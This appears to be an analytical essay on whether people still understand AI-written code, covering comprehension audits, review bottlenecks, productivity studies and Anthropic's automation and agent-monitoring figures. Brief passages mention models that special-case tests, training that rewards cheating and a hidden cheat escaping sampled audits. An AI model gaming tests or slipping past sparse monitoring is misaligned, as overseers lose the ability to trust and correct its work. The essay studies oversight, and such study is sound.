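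*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) defines a rubber stamp as approval that would have been the same whatever the content. By this definition, a one-word approval isn't necessarily a rubber stamp, because the person may have read and considered the reasons. Someone given a long explanation may still rubber-stamp a recommendation. Lumbroso cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

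He proposes that the agent record, for every important choice, what would have made it choose differently. Suppose the agent keeps late fees separate from the amount owed. It records that it did this because the contract forbids charging fees on fees, and that it would otherwise have added them together. To test that claim, someone who has seen only the record predicts what the agent would do if the contract allowed fees on fees. Then the company gives a fresh copy of the same model the original request with that one change. If the agent still keeps the fees separate, the choice may not have depended on the stated reason.

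The test doesn't reveal why a model did something, and Lumbroso says a wrong prediction is a reason to investigate rather than reach a verdict. The test also hasn't been tried at any scale, and the successes he describes come from his own projects. In one, AI systems built a mobile app in a language he never needed to read. He could check for himself whether the app did each thing it was supposed to do. He could read and question the reasons for the technical choices but couldn't verify them.

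Lumbroso's example of failure comes from Virginia's criminal courts. A risk score recommended some offenders for alternatives to prison, and judges could follow the recommendation or impose a normal sentence without giving a reason for either. Each year the state counted how often judges complied with its guidelines. A later study found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those of white defendants with the same score. Lumbroso claims only that counting decisions could not show why judges made them, not that requiring reasons would have closed the gap.

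Better tools might help people understand what they approve. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that shows a program as a map of its main parts and highlights what the agent has just changed. They randomly assigned 16 developers to use either the map and a chat window or only the chat. Both groups finished every task and scored similarly on the main comprehension questions. The developers with the map showed a better understanding of how the parts related, which is part of design understanding, and they trusted the agent less. With only eight people in each group, the study is weak evidence that the map helped.

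### Comprehension audits, step by step

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test understanding directly. They designed comprehension audits for the leading AI companies, where a flaw that nobody notices could end up in the next model. An audit would go like this:

1. Independent auditors, who work inside the company for months, choose a contribution. This is a piece of work with a definite purpose, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and it may include hundreds of code changes. The auditors pick some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team that suddenly produces much more code with fewer review comments.
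2. They study the code and the records without telling the people responsible.
3. They call a meeting at short notice, which might last 90 minutes. The company proposes who should attend, but the auditors can insist on anyone who had a material part in the work.
4. The contributors explain what the work does, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display things, but not to analyse them or to answer questions.
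5. The auditors grade what the contributors understood when they approved the work, not what they have learned since.

Nobody has to know everything. For each important question, at least one of the people responsible must be able to answer. How deep the answer has to go depends on the subject:

| Depth | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
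| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The inner workings of a trained model and the root causes of its behaviour, where contributors need to know no more than the field does |

The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass means there are gaps in less important areas, which the team must close by a deadline. One critical gap is enough for a failure. The company must then stop releasing anything that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the team can show that it understands the work. If a unit keeps failing, it loses permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Managers must not punish individuals for a poor result.

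In a hypothetical audit, a team explains the design of its program well. The program trains many versions of a model, scores them and passes the best one on. The auditor asks what happens to a version whose training stops early, and the team leader says the program leaves it out of the ranking. In fact, the code fills in the missing scores with the median score of the completed versions, so a half-finished model could be chosen as the best. The leader doesn't know whether this has ever happened, and the team fails the audit.

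In another case, an engineer can't explain why a test gave strange results the first time. She ran it again and moved on, and her reasons for thinking this was safe turn out to be weak. But she can say what she did, what she left unresolved and where she would look if it happened again. She passes, with advice to be more careful, because the audit is meant to identify people who don't know what they built, not people who made a poor judgement.

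### How many audits it takes

Auditing every contribution would be impractical, so Bodkin and colleagues rely on samples. If 25% of a company's contributions would fail an audit, each random audit has a 75% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 17 independent audits all find nothing is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.75%, so 17 audits will find at least one failure more than 99% of the time.

If only 5% of contributions would fail, 17 audits would still have about a 42% chance (0.95^17) of finding no failures. It would take 90 audits to have a 99% chance of finding at least one.

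This many audits can detect a general loss of understanding, which is their purpose, but they are unlikely to find one particular fault. If a company makes 1,000 contributions in a quarter and one of them hides a serious cheat, 17 random audits have a 1.7% chance of picking it. Using warning signs to choose which contributions to audit might improve the odds. The audits might also change how people work. A 1996 experiment found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

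### Objections to the audits

Nobody has carried out a comprehension audit yet, so we can only estimate how much time one would take. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits over three months. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours for two auditors and 150 hours for the company's staff, excluding the time to train the auditors and give them access. That is about 45 hours of auditors' time and 7 hours of staff time per audit, which a leading AI company could easily spare. But the estimate also excludes the time that people would spend understanding work they would otherwise have left unread.

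Teams might rehearse. The short notice and follow-up questions are meant to make this difficult, but they might not always work. Suppose half of the teams that ought to fail bluff their way through. If 25% of contributions ought to fail, only 12.5% would then fail the audit, and 17 audits would still find at least one failure about 90% of the time. Bluffing therefore doesn't do much to hide a widespread problem. It matters more if failures are rare, or if the auditors want to know exactly how common they are.

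The auditors may also not want to find failures. Companies currently let outside evaluators in voluntarily, and there are only a few leading AI companies to work for, so an auditor who delays a release could lose access and income. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer legally required audits by auditors the company doesn't choose.

Even people who understand the code that trains a model may not know what the model will do. Its behaviour emerges from an enormous set of numbers that training adjusts, rather than from lines someone wrote. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) makes a related distinction between understanding a phenomenon and understanding how an AI generates its outputs. A team could explain every line of its training program, pass the audit, and still have produced a model that special-cases tests. People who read the source code of Thompson's compiler were in a similar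 position, because the compiler that ran differed from the source they had read.

Bodkin and colleagues deliberately leave this out of the standard because no team could meet that requirement. The audit can still catch some causes of bad behaviour. If a company trains a model on problems with faulty tests like Vaid's, somebody who understands those problems may notice that the training rewards cheating. But a pass is mainly evidence about the people who built the model, so the company would have to test the model itself separately.

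### How much understanding to require

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, had already proposed a threshold, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least that a person must understand for her oversight to be real. She must be able to:

- check an output beyond whether it looks plausible
- reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure
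- recognise when the work should stop and somebody else should decide

Being very good at one of these doesn't make up for lacking another.

For software engineers, the threshold includes knowing a program's assumptions, the ways it can fail and the reasons for its design, but not remembering a language's syntax. Lin and colleagues suggest testing this without AI, for instance by having an engineer diagnose a planted bug or trace the cause of a past incident. At the water company, she might have to say what must always be true of a customer's balance. These tests check whether a person is fit for her role, whereas a comprehension audit checks whether a team understood a particular piece of work.

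Like Bainbridge, Lin and colleagues argue that more reliable automation wouldn't remove the risk, even if the AI were perfectly trustworthy. They expect oversight to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below a threshold, but they give no measurement that shows this and no value for the threshold.

The law requires less. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024), requires makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. Overseers should be able to understand what the systems can and can't do and interpret their output correctly, but Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't clearly specify how much they have to understand.

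*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes two ways a regulator could check compliance. One is to use a checklist, which might ask whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. The other is to watch overseers at work and see whether they notice wrong outputs and step in when they should. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) shows why the checklist might not be enough. Overseers need to have the right information, notice the part that matters, and interpret it correctly, and a stop button doesn't help them do any of this.

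Article 14 also applies only to AI systems, not to all the software they write. The water company's billing program is ordinary software, even if an agent wrote all of it, so the article probably wouldn't require anybody to understand it.

### Who answers for unread code

Even when nobody has read a change, it usually has someone's name on it, as with the new engineer in Osmani's example. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because, like the part of a car that absorbs a crash, the person takes the blame for a system they could neither understand nor control.

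Lin and colleagues think that responsibility should follow control. If a company organises the work so that the reviewer can't understand what she approves, the people who organised it should answer for the result. Lin and colleagues say the company can fix this by changing how people work with the AI so that they understand more, narrowing what it expects of the reviewer, or giving the responsibility to a team that can check the work.

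Bodkin and colleagues hold a contribution's authors to a stricter standard. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much an AI did. But after a failed audit, an executive has to make sure the team fixes the problems.

The two proposals are compatible if the company gives people enough time to understand what they accept. If it doesn't, the manager who set the new engineer's targets is more to blame than the engineer. A rule assigning blame this way wouldn't make anybody understand the billing program, but it would give the manager a reason to find out whether anyone does.

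## What a requirement to understand would do to the speed of AI progress

It takes time to check whether anyone understands a program, and more time to learn how it works if nobody does. A water company can probably accept that delay. The delay would matter more to an AI company, because its agents write the code that trains and tests its next model. If people had to understand that code before the company could use it, AI might improve more slowly.

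### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the parts of a calculation they can share, so the remaining part limits the speed of the whole. The same arithmetic applies to understanding. Suppose that understanding takes up a share *u* of the time for a job, that nothing can speed it up, and that AI does everything else *k* times faster. Then:

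```
overall speed-up = 1 / (u + (1 - u) / k)
```

Say a job used to take 100 hours, and people spent 20 of them understanding the code. AI that is ten times faster cuts the other 80 hours to 8, so the job takes 28 hours and is 3.6 times faster overall. Even if AI did the other work instantly, the 20 hours would remain, so the job could be at most five times faster.

| Speed-up of everything else | Overall, if people still understand the code | Overall, if they skip that step |
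|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 12.5 times |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 125 times |

A company that skips reading its code is 1.5 times as fast as one that reads it if AI doubles the speed of the other work, and 26 times as fast if AI makes that work 100 times faster. The temptation to stop reading code therefore grows as AI improves, even if the need to understand the code stays the same.

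Companies that skip understanding sometimes have to redo a job, but this matters less as AI gets faster. If the other work takes 8 hours instead of 80, such a company could do the whole job three times and still finish before one that spends an extra 20 hours on understanding. Stronger reasons to require understanding are that some faults would go unnoticed and some could not be undone.

The 20 hours are an invented figure, and AI could raise or lower the real one. If programmers need 40 hours to study code they didn't write, the job takes 48 hours and the overall speed-up falls to 2.1. If an AI guide halves their study time to 10 hours, the speed-up rises to 5.6. If the company requires programmers to understand only the design, which might take 4 hours, the speed-up is 8.3 and the limit is 25.

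AI companies also spend a lot of time waiting for computers to run experiments. Suppose 30 of the 100 hours are spent on experiments that AI can't shorten, 20 on understanding and 50 on everything else. If AI does everything else ten times faster, the job takes 55 hours with understanding and 35 without. With understanding, it can also take 35 hours if people study the code while the experiments run. They would sometimes discover a mistake halfway through an expensive experiment, but the requirement would add almost no time.

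### More code and not much more software

The best evidence on how growing output affects code review comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

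Some of that increase might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after she started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI made developers about 1.5 times as productive by this measure. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

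The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
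| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. Roughly nine times as many now got no human review (32% of 3.1, compared with 11% of 1), while the number that got a written comment grew only by a factor of about 1.7. If the company had required comments on the same share of pull requests as before, and its reviewers had written no more than they did, its output could have grown only by that same factor of 1.7. A comment doesn't prove that the reviewer understood the code, but this gives a rough idea of how much a requirement to understand it might have slowed the company.

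The code didn't obviously get worse. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of all changes. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that has become harder to maintain. Nobody would have reverted the water company's mistake about working days, for instance, because nobody had noticed it.

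The results probably show the most that a company could have expected at the time, because the company studied had many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools. AI use raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Perhaps developers had to understand an older design before changing it, although the newer projects also used more modern technology, which may explain some of the difference.

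Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed software further, to its release, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the study of 100,000 GitHub developers that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. They used records of each developer's AI tools to compare developers who adopted a tool with similar ones who hadn't. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. The total increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. However, MIT Sloan reports that these developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. More new apps appeared in the major app stores, but people didn't use apps more overall.

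Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula with that elasticity, if both kinds of effort count equally, output is:

```
output = (0.5 × AI_effort^-3 + 0.5 × human_effort^-3)^(-1/3)
```

Both efforts start at 1. Raising AI effort to 2.8, to match the 180% increase in commits, raises output by 24%. An unlimited amount of AI effort would raise it by only 26%. This example assumes equal weights, but the result is close to what happened to releases.

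Understanding may not be the human bottleneck. People also have to decide what to build, test it, agree on a release date and persuade somebody to use it. Each release may contain more changes than before, so counting releases may understate progress. Developers may use agents for experiments they never meant to publish, or the agents may write more code than the job needs. Most of these problems would remain if a company stopped reading its code. Data from He and colleagues, who measured reviewers' load directly, are better evidence about review.

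### Human attention at Anthropic

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark predicted that people would stop writing code and only review it once Claude's code was as good as theirs. If reviewers can't keep up, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". Favaro and Clark cite Amdahl's law, by which the steps that aren't sped up limit how fast the whole process can go, and say that code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. In *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to developing software with agents, Anthropic similarly tells customers that once agents write the code, the delays move to planning, review, testing and deployment, "which still run at human speed".

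Anthropic gave more detail in an October study of its own workforce. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. Even an agent that did its own part instantly would shorten such a session by only a fifth, by Amdahl's law. But an agent's wait matters little if its user is busy with five others, so the 80% doesn't mean that people are delaying four-fifths of the work. The people may also be giving instructions or making decisions, neither of which requires reading the code.

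The study also estimated that reading all the output of their interactive sessions with Claude could take some teams more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). That would be burdensome but possible. The estimate excludes whatever the agents produce when nobody is directing them, and reading something once is often not enough to understand it.

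It is hard to tell how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research as a whole. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR applied several standard economic models to the eightfold figure, assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output (Kwa 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree.

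METR later studied the pace of Anthropic's progress with access to unpublished results. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that by October the company was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant to people. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

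By then, Anthropic's engineers were producing more than 45 times as much code as in 2024, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast, so code wasn't the only thing limiting progress. The difference doesn't show how much time went into understanding the code, because research also needs ideas and computing power.

### What forecasts assume about people

The AI Futures Project uses the automated coder as a milestone in its forecasts. An AI system can reach it even if nobody understands the code it writes. But if people must understand each change before a company uses it, an automated coder speeds up everything except that step.

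Anthropic's R&D Automation Index also provides little information about human understanding. It rates how much of the company's AI research Claude does, on a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without any human in the loop. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading is level AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. No area of work that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still gave the August figure in mid-October.

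Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 research tasks in its internal records for July, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. A person at AL4 corrects Claude's course and approves its output, but as Bodkin and colleagues point out, the definition doesn't require her to understand it. By this definition, Claude could lead all of Anthropic's research whether people checked every line or approved everything unread. Research would progress much faster if people approved everything unread, at least until something went wrong.

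Other figures from Anthropic suggest how little human supervision agents can get. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any given time in August. Automatic monitors check every action before an agent takes it, and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. Only about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person. This monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour, so it isn't meant to help anyone understand the research.

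Boris Cherny's "Steps of AI Adoption", a scale for companies, also leaves out understanding. According to the blog Rentier Digital, a company at step 0 uses AI for nothing important, and at step 1 a person works side by side with one agent. By step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents are running, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Bodkin and colleagues observe that neither step 3, where Cherny placed Anthropic, nor step 4 involves any check that people understand the work. A company could move up the scale because its agents had improved or because its managers had become less careful.

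Rentier Digital gives an example of what such a ladder misses. A team had protected the separation between parts of its system for months. An agent removed that separation in a single commit while doing exactly what somebody asked, because it lacked the context for why the separation mattered.

Forecasts in which AI builds its own successors depend most on leaving people out. In one of Favaro and Clark's scenarios, the pace of AI development is "determined entirely by the availability of compute", and people mostly oversee and check the work. Compute can set the pace alone only if the next model doesn't have to wait for people to finish. Suppose a new generation of AI takes a year to develop, and people spend 2.4 months of that understanding it. If each generation must wait until people understand the last one, there can be at most five generations a year, even if AI does the rest of the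 work instantly.

Some researchers doubt that companies would wait for humans. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Many expected an early stage in which AI speeds up research but human oversight still limits the pace. One professor predicted that once AI can complete whole cycles of research and humans are the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

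A company that required its staff to understand the software its AI systems wrote would fall behind rivals that didn't, and the gap would grow as AI improved. Favaro and Clark make a similar point about pausing AI development. They think that a slowdown would probably be good if it gave society time to adapt, but that a pause by one company would mainly change which company was ahead. A requirement to understand would likewise have to bind all the leading companies, and somebody would have to check that they complied.

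### Why a company might stop reading its code

A company may stop reading its code because its other checks have improved, because it is taking more risk for fear of falling behind, or because its reviewers ran out of time, without anyone deciding to stop. So the change doesn't necessarily show that its AI is good enough, though people who expect rapid progress may take it that way.

There is good evidence that reviewers are short of time. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that this volume leads teams to adopt AI reviewers. In He and colleagues' company, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved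 without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers hadn't necessarily come to trust the code, since a developer's AI-written changes were at least as likely to get a human review as the same developer's other changes that month.

People also left code unread before the newest models existed, so it evidently didn't take an automated coder for them to stop checking. *On Autopilot?* (January 2026) found that most pull requests a person wrote with AI were closed without any explicit review. Contributors who had written little of a project's code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than its core members did. This may be partly because people used AI for easy tasks.

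More capable models probably explain some of the change at the leading companies. A chart of OpenAI's spending, discussed by Willison (2026), suggests that its researchers used coding agents far more from late July. The median researcher's agents cost about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that staff had gained access to the model that became Astra. This fits roon's remark that people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier. But a better model that people use four times as much also gives them far more code to read, so the timing is just as consistent with people lacking the attention to read it all.

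Anthropic argues more directly that its AI is good enough. Many of its staff think Claude's code was about as good as human code by mid-2026, and the company expected it to be better within a year. But Anthropic used to review its engineers' code, so equal quality isn't by itself a reason to stop reviewing code. If engineers merge eight times as many lines with the same rate of faults per line, there will be eight times as many faults.

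Better checks could make up for some of this. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Excellent engineers had missed these bugs, so the reviewer is useful. But if there are eight times as many faults and the reviewer stops a third of them, more than five times as many as before will still get through. Matching the old level of safety would require code much better than human code, or checks that catch far more faults.

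### How to tell the explanations apart

Outsiders could learn a lot from how the company's software fails and where the company uses it:

| What to look at | If the AI is good enough | If checks have replaced reading | If the company is taking more risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious faults in unread code, compared with similar code that people read | No more common, even before the checks run | More common before the checks run, but not afterwards | More common after the checks have run |
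| Repairs when something new goes wrong | Agents make them quickly and correctly | Quick if a check points to the fault, slow otherwise | Slow, because nobody knows the code |
| Where code goes unread | Even where failure is costly and hard to detect | Wherever the checks are strong | Wherever deadlines are tight |
| What reviewers do when they have more time | Leave the code unread | Leave the code unread and improve the checks | Go back to reading |

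The most useful comparison is between the fault rates of code that people have read and code they haven't. But a sensible team leaves its safest changes unread, so unread code could have fewer faults even if reading prevents many of them. A company could avoid this bias by choosing at random which changes people read. It would also have to look equally hard for faults in both groups, because people who have read a change are more likely to notice later that it is wrong.

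Such an experiment has to be large, because serious faults are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 changes that somebody reads causes a serious fault, compared with two in 1,000 that nobody reads. A company would need about 23,500 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. The company that He and colleagues studied took about seven months on average to produce 47,000 pull requests, and a leading AI company could surely do it faster. Nobody should leave changes to payments or medical software unread for the sake of an experiment, but a company could plant faults in a copy of the software and see whether its checks catch them.

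The median repair time may fall because agents fix thousands of small bugs in minutes, even if the few failures that need a person now take weeks. A company should therefore report its slowest repairs separately and say whether anyone understood the code before it failed.

When failures are expensive, a company's willingness to use code that no one has read is also evidence of how reliable the AI is, but mainly if the company itself would pay for them. A company that promised to compensate customers for wrong bills would have a reason to find out how reliable its agents were, so its decision to use unread code would be much stronger evidence than the same decision by a company whose customers bore the cost.

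In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that AI companies collect some of this evidence. Companies would look back at the defects they had found, record how much human and automated review each one had received, and report how common serious defects were and how long they took to find. Bodkin and colleagues object that such figures arrive late and don't show when automation has gone too far. But the figures would still be much better evidence of capability than the fact that nobody reads the code.

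Outsiders currently have only the information that companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". If a company's unread code were as reliable as the code people had read, the company would have good commercial reasons to publish a comparison of the two.
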